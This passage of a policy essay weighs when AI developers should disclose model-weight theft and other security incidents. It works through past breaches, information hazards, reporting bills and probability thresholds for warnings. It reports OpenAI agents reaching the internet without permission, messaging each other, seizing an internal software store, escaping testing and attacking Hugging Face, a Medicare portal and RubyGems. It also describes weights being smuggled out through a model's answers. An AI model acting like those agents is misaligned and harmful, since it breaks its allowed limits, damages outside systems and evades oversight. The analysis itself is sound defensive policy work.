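At a meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees that a hacker had broken into the company's messaging system earlier that year. They also told the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

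No known harm followed from this silence. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, so defenders outside the company had little to prepare for. The weak point is OpenAI's judgement about who the hacker was, which it made without asking the FBI. The FBI could have compared the intruder's traces with those from other cases. If the company was wrong, its rivals missed an early sign that a state was interested in their research. The developer in the invented case faces a worse version of the same problem, because its intruder's tools resemble those of a state.

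Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify as a case of silence. Outsiders reached the restricted model through a contractor's systems on its launch day, 7 April 2026, and the public learned of it from Bloomberg 14 days later, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from the journalists, in which case it had kept nothing back. The outsiders showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and described their motive as curiosity.

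The group had used the model regularly for those two weeks, though reportedly not for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The leak formula used earlier for limited circles also makes a leak likely, at 86% if each of 2,000 people has one chance in 1,000 of letting the secret out. Lindner also asserted that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond how easily the group had got in.

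The approved companies would have learned from a prompt notice that their head start over attackers was shorter than they thought. They were already looking for flaws as fast as they could, so the notice might have changed little.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI's own models attacked outsiders. No one had stolen the models, but OpenAI still held information that other organisations needed.

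When Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July, about ten days after the attack, that its models were responsible, but its August technical report suggests that its staff were unaware of this for nearly all of that time. On 17 July they contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had collected, contacted the company again, and learned that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely link that day.

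The intrusion had ended on 13 July, so an earlier call after that date would have saved Hugging Face some investigation but not stopped the attack. OpenAI's more serious failure came earlier. On 26 May a team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were probing the network, and staff let the test continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They took the store offline, told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got out again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

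It is unclear whom OpenAI could have warned in May or June, since the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. But in May the agents had used Hugging Face access keys that other people had carelessly left in public. If OpenAI had investigated this then, it could have told Hugging Face about those keys, although the agents found other keys in July.

Most of this rests on OpenAI's own account. Arnold and Llerena had noted that the company's first announcement left several questions open, including how quickly it told affected parties. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the early signs and the notice to Hugging Face.

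The period of silence is clearer in the Australian case. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved data, some of it not public. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

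OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a full account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The agency did not need a full account to start work. The five-paragraph email it eventually received was enough for its staff to look for the flaw and begin strengthening the system. During the 29-day delay, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same way in, though there is no sign that anybody did.

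The email also went to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours later and began to test the claim after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI wrote. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, which Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) puts at nearly three months, but his own government caused some of the later delay.

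The table divides the time in the three cases with the clearest dates.

| Case | Harmful activity before the company knew | Silence after it knew | Time recipients then took to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, from the first forged certificate | 9 days | 41 days | About 5 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day | Already responding |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 4 days |

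A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have made a large difference at DigiNotar and a moderate one in Australia. It would have changed nothing at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet worked out what its agents had done.

The RubyGems case may belong in either category. RubyGems is a public library where programmers download components written in Ruby. In May 2026 its maintainers suspended new accounts while dealing with a flood of malicious uploads, some of which tried to steal users' access keys. Four months later, outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents were very probably responsible. The uploads carried labels pointing to the company and used tricks similar to those of other agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reported that the company was looking into the claim.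 OpenAI also said the tasks it had set were benign, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*.

The researchers reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack before they published their findings. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations and thought both were bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after two similar incidents, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. The first is at least plausible, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back through billions of test and training runs. RubyGems already had the malicious uploads to study, so it needed OpenAI's help less than a hospital facing a stolen model would need the developer's. Still, if the maintainers had known the source, they might not have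 treated the uploads as the work of a criminal gang.

Regulators heard about only some of these events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) finds that OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems, and that it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI attributes this partly to doubt about what the European rules cover. An incident is reportable if it causes "serious harm to property", but that seems to mean damage to physical objects. It is also unclear how far the law covers unreleased models, though this probably mattered less for reporting the Hugging Face intrusion, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general release on 9 July.

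If OpenAI had known about the RubyGems incident in May and told a regulator, officials could have asked it to search for similar incidents before its agents reached the Medicare portal in June. If it did not know, a reporting rule alone could not have helped. LawAI therefore wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid the duty to report by not looking. LawAI would also let the state send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness.

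### The secrets that nobody found

Outsiders exposed most of the concealed breaches described here. A Gmail user revealed DigiNotar's breach, journalists revealed OpenAI's 2023 intrusion, and independent researchers traced the RubyGems attack. Uber's breach became public after the company changed its chief executive. With less alert observers or different leadership, some of these cases would have stayed secret, and others like them presumably have.

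This could make silence look more harmful than it usually is, because harm attracts attention. Suppose that companies conceal 100 breaches and that silence leads to avoidable harm in ten of them. If 60% of the harmful cases come to light but only 10% of the harmless ones, the public record will contain six harmful cases and nine harmless ones. A reader would conclude that silence does harm 40% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the record will overstate the harm whenever harmful cases are more likely to come to light than harmless ones.

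A second kind of missing case distorts it in the other direction. The interception in Iran came to light because one browser displayed an error. Investigators who had not heard of a weight theft would probably record an attack planned with the stolen model as an ordinary intrusion, so harm that the silence contributed to would go uncounted. With weight theft, this distortion could well be the larger of the two, because a state that steals a model has strong reasons to use it quietly.

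Prompt warnings are also easy to overlook, because when a company tells the right people and they fix the flaw, there is often no attack to report. Comodo's handling of its breach is much less famous than DigiNotar's, partly because so little happened afterwards.

Governments could improve the evidence without making every theft public immediately. The most useful detail about the RSA theft emerged because ten-year confidentiality agreements expired. If confidential reports of weight thefts became public after a fixed period, perhaps five years, researchers could compare the thefts officials had kept secret with those they had shared. LawAI proposes that California publish anonymised findings every year and whenever they are urgent. That information would come sooner, but with so few frontier developers, it might not stay anonymous for long.

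## Whether a public announcement helps attackers

A clinic outside every warning network needs to hear of a theft within weeks. Reports released after five years would help researchers but come too late for the clinic, and only a public announcement is likely to reach it in time. The announcement would also reach criminals, terrorists and foreign spies who want the stolen model, and some people favour silence for that reason alone.

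### Attention without technical detail

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent possibility that others could already have found, even if they reveal no new data or ideas. A person who wants to do harm has to work out which of countless ways is most promising, and public discussion of a country's worst weaknesses helps them choose.

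If the developer in the hypothetical case published the intruder's route, or the flaws its model had found, other attackers could use those details directly. A statement that says only that someone has copied a dangerous model contains no such details, so its main risk is the attention it attracts.

Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom observes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. By the earlier estimate, a secret shared by 200 people has about a 63% chance of leaking within 60 days. A leak about a hidden theft would probably attract more interest than a plain announcement, and it would not include advice for defenders.

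### What al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999

The standard evidence for attention hazards is a message found on a computer in Kabul. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan, a Wall Street Journal reporter bought two computers from a man who said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about biological weapons, wrote that his side had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The two men started a weapons programme the next month.

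Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997. Cohen said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

This is unusually direct evidence, because al-Zawahiri helped make the decision and was writing privately to a colleague. But al-Qaeda's interest may have had other causes. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which was a demonstration rather than a warning. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as a possible motive. In 1998, Bin Laden had also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. The publicity may have steered a group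 that already wanted such weapons towards one kind, but it probably did not make the group want them. One message also cannot show how often this happens, since groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing had no reason to write about it.

The programme failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first microbiologist al-Zawahiri relied on could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's biosecurity centre, gives a more alarming account, in which al-Qaeda copied methods from scientific journals and began culturing anthrax. It dates the start of this work to 2001, two years after the message. In that message, al-Zawahiri listed the journal articles he hoped someone could get for him.

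The warnings al-Zawahiri noticed also differed from a theft notice in suggesting that anyone could make a biological weapon cheaply. A developer announcing a theft would tell would-be attackers that someone else has a valuable file, which is much less encouraging unless they can get it.

### Buyers, extortionists and copycats

After an announcement, criminals might try to buy the stolen copy, and rival intelligence services might try to steal it from the thief. Greig reports that in the LLMjacking trade, some gangs already break in and then hand over to others who resell the stolen access. But a thief who wants to sell a model will advertise it whether or not the developer says anything, and a foreign intelligence service that stole one has little reason to sell it. The announcement would matter most to rival spies, who would learn that a stolen copy exists. The developer can make their search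 harder by not naming the suspected thief.

A public announcement has a mixed effect on extortion. The thief can no longer demand money to keep the theft secret, but can still threaten to post the weights online. Bostrom points out that blackmail works only if the target believes the blackmailer has something damaging. News of the theft would make impostors more believable. A gang that had never seen the model could threaten a hospital with it, and the hospital would have no quick way to check whether the gang had it.

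A public announcement might prompt copycats to attack the same developer, because they now know that someone has succeeded. Fireworks AI disclosed the first of its two breaches in early October 2026, and intruders reached its development machines on 24 October. The timing fits a copycat attack but is weak evidence of one. The first intruders used internal Fireworks credentials, while the later ones came in through an outside cloud provider, and Fireworks has not said who they were, according to Claims Journal. Poor security could just as easily explain two breaches in a month. Serious attackers hardly need an announcement to know that frontier developers are worth robbing. They do benefit from learning that a developer's defences have failed, but mainly while the gap is still open, so the developer should close off the maintenance account before announcing the theft.

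### Confirming what the model can do

Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can encourage others to attempt it. Announcing a theft could have this effect if it revealed that the model had a new ability. If the developer has already published the model's test results, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, the announcement reveals only that someone else may have the model.

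The invented developer has published nothing, so an announcement would reveal both that the model exists and what it can do. An ability to carry out cyberattacks would surprise few people in late 2026, since open models such as GLM-5.3 can already write working attacks. OpenAI also announced in July that its own models had hacked Hugging Face (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press). That was a more striking demonstration of this ability than the sentence or two that a theft notice would need.

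The pathogen work is more sensitive. If the developer named an organism or a technique, it might point an attacker to a line of work that other models could also help with. Even if the developer has already published such results, repeating them in a widely read notice would bring them to far more people, which is the problem Bostrom describes.

By a rough calculation, even a small added risk of a second attack could outweigh the benefit of a public notice. Suppose the developer warns a limited circle on day 3, and the hospital networks outside it would bear a fifth of the $1 billion of harm assumed earlier. A public notice on the same day would avoid about $15 million of harm if it led half of those networks to prepare, or about $4 million if it led only 13% to prepare. Suppose also that an attack by a second group with a copy of the weights would do another $1 billion of harm. The notice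 would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of that attack by more than about 1.5 percentage points in the first case, or 0.4 in the second.

These thresholds are low enough to take the attention hazard seriously. Still, the second group would have to get the file from a foreign state, and a notice that leaves out the thief's identity seems unlikely to help them much. The danger would be greater if the thief were a criminal looking for buyers.

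### Why a stolen file differs from a software flaw

The best measurements of what happens after an announcement come from software flaws. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for attacks that began before the public knew about the flaw. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched download records from 11 million computers to see when those files first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. For 11 of these, nobody had previously reported such early attacks.

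After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The researchers recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files each day, most likely, they thought, because other criminals had copied attacks that were known to work. They also dated the first attacks on a wider set of flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and found that 42% of these were attacked within 30 days of disclosure.

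The study has no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, so disclosure may not explain the whole increase. Some flaws may have become public because attacks were already spreading. The data also come only from users of one company's antivirus products, and they count attempted attacks, which may not have succeeded. But the increase is so large that disclosure very probably caused much of it.

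The same study also shows that silence harmed victims. Before disclosure, they had no fix to install, and their antivirus software could not recognise the attack. In this period, attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data. Disclosure therefore helped the few people whom skilled attackers had chosen as targets, but it exposed many others to criminals who had not known about the flaw.

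Attackers often do not wait for an announcement. Of the security flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, attackers exploited about 29% on or before the day the flaw was published, up from 24% in 2024, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*.

A theft announcement should not cause anything like the increase in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras measured. Anyone who reads a full description of a software flaw can try to exploit it, but reading about a stolen model does not give anyone a copy. The number of people able to misuse the model grows only if the thief sells, shares or loses the file. If the thief posts it online, that is worse than an ordinary disclosure, because software makers can fix a flaw but nobody can fix every copy of a model.

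The comparison does apply to the flaws found by the invented developer's model. If the developer listed them in a public notice before fixes were ready, any competent criminal could exploit them without the model. The comparison also applies to distillation, which anyone with enough accounts can attempt. The US agencies' public warning in September, reported by eSecurity Planet, therefore drew attention to a method that others could copy. A notice saying only that weights had been stolen would be less useful to imitators.

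### Whether people would panic

Officials also worry that a frightening announcement will cause panic, but sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist who studied disasters from the 1950s onwards, used "panic" to mean blind flight in which people stop caring about others. He found that people in danger more often looked for their relatives, helped strangers and tried to find out what was happening.

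On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. Many people thought they were about to die, but most of them looked for shelter, called their families or searched for confirmation.

Overreaction is a more realistic concern than panic. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but roughly 140,000 left. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a major American fuel line. Each driver had a sensible reason to fill up, but together they bought so much petrol that they worsened the shortage and thousands of stations ran out.

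A weight theft gives people no area to evacuate and little reason to hoard goods, though some might withdraw cash if they thought the stolen model could break into banks. Clear advice should help. Mexico's public alert about stolen radioactive cobalt in 2013 could warn people not to open a container, and a theft notice could ask them to install updates. The reaction to OpenAI's announcement in July is also mildly reassuring, as *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) describes people calling for more transparency. However, that incident had already ended, while a stolen model would remain a threat.

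The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that officials' own fear of panic can do damage, for instance by leading them to withhold information people need. The evidence in the last two sections suggests that, after a weight theft, too many people ignoring the notice is a more likely problem than too many reacting to it.

### The argument among biosecurity researchers

Biologists have argued for decades over whether to discuss dangerous possibilities openly. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009) argues that officials, by constantly warning of bioterrorism, explained to terrorists why biological weapons would be useful to them. But the record he describes shows that the warnings had had little effect by then. No terrorist group had carried out a mass-casualty biological attack, and he found no sign that al-Qaeda had resumed its programme after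 2001. The FBI had attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an American army scientist.

Lack of skill probably held these groups back more than lack of ideas. A model that gives real help with pathogen work could supply some of that skill, so attention may be more dangerous now than it was in 2009. This strengthens the case for keeping biological details out of a public notice, especially if the thief might pass the model on.

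*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) shows that both openness and secrecy can backfire. Besides the case of al-Qaeda, it cites the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of biological weapons in war. Japan took the ban as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons worked, and developed its own.

One example of harmful secrecy is a botulinum toxin that researchers reported in 2013. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it, so fewer laboratories could develop a treatment. When other scientists eventually obtained the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. The secrecy protected people from a smaller danger than the discoverers feared and made their mistake harder to catch. A developer that keeps all the details of a theft secret runs a similar risk, because no outsider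 can check its account.

Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how skilled the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers probably have it already. If they are many and unskilled, sharing even an obvious idea may help them, because they might not have thought of it. In the invented case, the skilled attacker already has the model. Unskilled attackers would gain little from learning of the theft, but might gain something from a hint about pathogens.

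News coverage may supply such hints even if the notice omits them. In 2018 scientists published methods for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Esvelt (2018) observes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that media coverage then spelled out the implications, which spread the hazard efficiently. A very vague theft notice could have the same effect, because reporters would ask experts to imagine the worst things the model might do.

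Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about hazardous biological ideas, point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring nearly all the benefit and avoid most of the risk. This supports notifying only a small group for the pathogen work, since few companies make DNA to order, but not for software updates, which millions of people have to install.

RAND's *Living Framework* offers a way to make such decisions in stages. Researchers score the probability and the impact of misuse, each on a five-point scale, and the combined score places the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical. Riskier projects can often continue if the researchers withhold methods or data. One of the assessments can take place up to eight weeks after a project begins, which is far too slow for responding to a theft. But a developer could score each fact about a model and draft a notice before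 any theft occurs.

### What the notice could contain

In the invented case, the developer could divide the facts as follows.

| Fact | In the public notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may have copied a model | Yes | People outside the limited circle have no other way to learn of it |
| The model is good at cyberattacks | Yes, in general terms | It explains the urgency, and similar abilities are already public |
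| The model helps with pathogen work | No | The public can do little about it, and synthesis firms can hear privately |
| Flaws the model has found | Not before fixes are available | Anyone could use them |
| The suspected thief | No | Rival spies would know where to look |
| The intruder's route and server addresses | No | Copycats could use the route, and investigators are watching the servers |

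The notice itself could be four sentences long:

> Earlier this month we discovered that an intruder had copied a large amount of data from our systems, possibly including an unreleased AI model. The model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Please install security updates within two days of their release, and disconnect from the internet any device that no longer receives them. If anyone threatens you with this model or offers to sell it, contact the police.

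Leaving out the pathogen work is easier to defend than RSA's incomplete warning in 2011, though the two could look similar. RSA's customers could have acted on the missing fact, while readers of this notice can do almost nothing about pathogens. Even so, the omission is defensible only if the developer tells the synthesis firms and public health bodies. If the developer had already published the model's biology results, leaving them out would protect very little and might look evasive, so the notice could link to them without repeating them.

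Even this notice would alert the intruder, so the investigators might ask the developer to hold it until day 63. But if the news leaked on day 20, a developer that had already written the notice could publish it within the hour, before reporters and impostors supplied their own details.

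## How certain a developer must be before it warns anyone

The draft public notice describes the stolen data as "possibly including" an AI model, because the developer cannot prove what the encrypted transfers contained and may never be able to. Defenders could lose most of the time in which a warning would help if the developer waits for proof, but they will waste effort and may stop paying attention if it warns them after every suspicious event. How certain the developer should be depends on who would receive the warning and what they would do with it.

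### Why a theft is hard to confirm

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing stops working when someone steals model weights. The evidence of a theft is indirect, mostly records of who opened the file and what left the network.

Those records are often gone by the time anyone looks for them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that spies discovered in 2025 had spent a median of 122 days inside a network. A company that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days would by then have deleted the first month's records, including those showing how the intruder got in. Intruders using one malicious program, Brickstorm, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. They install it on routers and similar equipment, which store little evidence that could confirm an intrusion. Intruders can also alter the logs that survive, as DigiNotar's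 did.

Network traffic may not show whether weights were stolen either. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that an intruder who controls the computers running a model could hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers. A fast leak could finish before anyone intervened, while one that took days or weeks would give staff a chance to catch it. A leak spread over months or years would be the hardest to notice, though the model might lose its value before the thief had all the weights.

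An insider may not need the network, since two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. An outsider with a valid login can be almost as hard to spot. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an intruder used valid credentials belonging to Uber's supplier Fireworks to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts.

Many victims learn of a breach from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% of organisations found the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside body and 14% heard from the attacker. An intelligence service is unlikely to announce its theft, so a developer may get proof only when a copy of the model turns up on a seized server or in someone else's product. By then the thief may already have misused the model.

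A developer that has found no evidence of theft should therefore be careful how it says so. Fireworks' first notice, which the company later had to correct, reported no evidence of access to customers' models. That may have been accurate, but a customer could easily have read it to mean that no one had accessed them.

### What starts the clock

Under the FRONTIER Act, one of two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives, the reporting period would begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The test depends on the facts the developer has, so executives could not delay the report by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. Unauthorized access to the weights would be enough, even if the developer could not show that anyone copied them.

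Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. This seems to require an actual belief, which gives a sceptical executive more room to argue against reporting. But the bill covers more events, including attempts with a credible prospect of success. It lists "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated" as reportable in itself, so a developer might have to report evidence that it did not find convincing. The bill also covers serious near misses in which only luck prevented an incident, for example if a thief's server ran out of space halfway through the transfer.

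The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for essential services and many digital companies, requires a company to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. In that warning, the company must state whether it suspects a malicious act caused the incident. Under the detailed rules for cloud companies and some other digital providers, a company is aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. It needs less certainty about the consequences, because an incident can be significant if it is capable of causing serious damage. NIS2 clearly covers large cloud companies that host models, but whether it covers a developer depends on the services the developer sells in Europe.

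The table applies the three texts to the same evidence. A regulator might read some of the wording differently.

| Evidence | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | NIS2, where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stop an intruder just before the weights | No report | Report, if the attempt had a credible prospect of success | Report only if the intrusion could have caused serious damage |
| Encrypted data are leaving at night, and nobody has yet looked for an innocent cause | Probably no report yet | Probably no report yet | No report yet, but the company must assess the event quickly |
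| The account could read the weights, nobody authorised the transfers, and their total size matches | Report | Report | Early warning that mentions suspected malice |

The last row describes the invented case on day 1, when all three texts would probably require a report. Their wording matters more for failed attempts, which are useful warnings to rival developers even though the thief got nothing.

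Both bills allow a developer to correct or add to a report, and Moran's requires the Commerce Department to design its rules for cases where the facts are incomplete. Under Moran's bill, a late report could cost up to $2 million a day, whereas a premature one would cost little, so lawyers will probably advise a developer to tell the government early. But the bill's legal protection covers only reports to the government, so a developer that warned a hospital on the same evidence would not be protected.

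### The probability that justifies a warning

Let *q* be the probability that the theft is real, *B* the harm a warning would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the warning, which arises either way. The expected gain from warning is *qB* − *C*, so a warning is worthwhile when:

*q* > *C* / *B*

A warning can also do damage that occurs only if the weights were stolen, such as alerting the thief. This damage should be subtracted from *B*. When deciding whether to tell more people, the developer should count only the additional harm averted and the additional downsides.

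The numbers below continue the earlier example of a $1 billion attack in which half of the warned hospital networks prepare. Telling all of them on day 3 instead of day 63 would avert $77 million of harm, $62 million at networks inside the limited circle and $15 million at networks outside it. Suppose also that the government, if told, has a 1% chance of destroying every copy before anyone misuses the model, which is worth $10 million. Telling a circle of 200 people carries a 63% chance of a leak, so it would reduce that value by about $6 million on average, and a public notice would eliminate the remaining $4 million. The public notice might also add 0.2 percentage points to the chance that a second group gets the model and uses it in a similar attack, which adds $2 million of expected harm. The figures for the cost of each notice, which cover staff time, defenders' extra work and lost business,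 are invented.

| Notice | Extra harm averted if the theft is real | Extra cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government only | $10 million | $0.2 million | 2% |
| Limited circle | $62 million − $6 million = $56 million | $10 million | 18% |
| Public | $15 million − $4 million − $2 million = $9 million | $8 million | 89% |

The threshold for a government report is low because a report costs little. The threshold for a public notice is high because warning the limited circle has already produced most of the benefit. The public-notice threshold is also the least stable of the three. It would fall to 62% if investigators had no chance of destroying the copies. If only 13% of networks responded, a public notice on day 3 would not be worthwhile however certain the developer was, while the threshold for the limited circle would rise only to about 26%, because fewer networks would spend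 money on preparations.

A developer can tell other companies about the flaws its model has found in their software without reaching any threshold of certainty that its weights were stolen. The flaws exist either way, so fixing them is not wasted work if there was no theft.

These calculations count everyone's losses and gains. A developer that counted only its own would include the lost customers and lawsuits that could follow a warning, but little of the harm to hospitals that a warning could prevent. It would therefore want far more certainty before warning anyone, which is a good reason for lawmakers to set the threshold.

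### What an alarm adds

A developer can estimate *q* by starting with how common thefts are and adjusting for new evidence. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes an alarm for weights leaking through a model's answers. The alarm replays requests on a trusted computer and adds up small discrepancies across many answers. If ordinary traffic stays like the traffic used to set up the alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. In the paper's tests, an earlier kind of alarm, which reacted to single suspicious words, went off on nearly every harmless stream of answers. The new alarm missed some slow leaks, so a theft is still possible when it hasn't gone off.

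Suppose that the chance of a leak from a monitored system is one in 1,000, and that the alarm catches 90% of leaks and goes off falsely on 1% of harmless systems. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theft after the alarm is:

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8%

Suppose that weights have been stolen from 100 of 100,000 systems, and that an alarm detects 90% of thefts and has a false-positive rate of 1%. There would be 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Because thefts are so rare, only about 8% of alarms would be real. In this example, an 8% chance of a real theft is enough for a report to the government but not for a warning to the limited circle.

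More evidence can change this probability quickly. If the developer also finds nightly transfers that add up to the size of the weights, and such transfers are 20 times as likely after a theft as without one, the probability rises to 64%. If the intruder's tools also resemble those of a foreign intelligence service, and that is three times as likely after a theft, it rises to 84%. The developer would then have a strong case for warning the limited circle, but not the 89% needed for a public notice.

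This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. But a single security test commissioned by the developer could explain the alarm, the transfers and the tools. The developer should check for one before it warns anyone.

### What false alarms cost

If a developer warns the limited circle whenever the probability reaches 18%, more than four in five of the warnings that only just qualify will be false, and members may start to ignore them. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

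Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no such pattern, as a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. The first study measured deaths, which are better evidence than self-reports, but other differences between areas could explain part of its result. Warning fatigue is probably real but weaker than officials tend to fear.

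The formula can include fatigue as a cost *f* that arises only when a warning is false:

*q* > (*C* + *f*) / (*B* + *f*)

Suppose that after a false warning, a tenth of the networks that would otherwise have responded to the next warning ignore it, and that there is a 50% chance that a real theft follows. Then *f* is about $3 million, and the threshold for warning the limited circle rises from 18% to 22%. Fatigue on this scale justifies some extra checking, but not waiting for proof.

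A warning should work better if it states how likely the theft is. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they also saw the probability of frost. A hospital told that a theft is about 60% likely has less reason to feel misled if it turns out not to have happened.

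A developer also needs a way to withdraw a warning. Hawaii was slow to correct its false missile alert partly because the state's emergency agency had no procedure for withdrawing one. The developer could draft a withdrawal when it writes the warning and, if the warning proves false, send it to the same people through the same channel. The withdrawal should explain what caused the mistake and which precautions are worth keeping.

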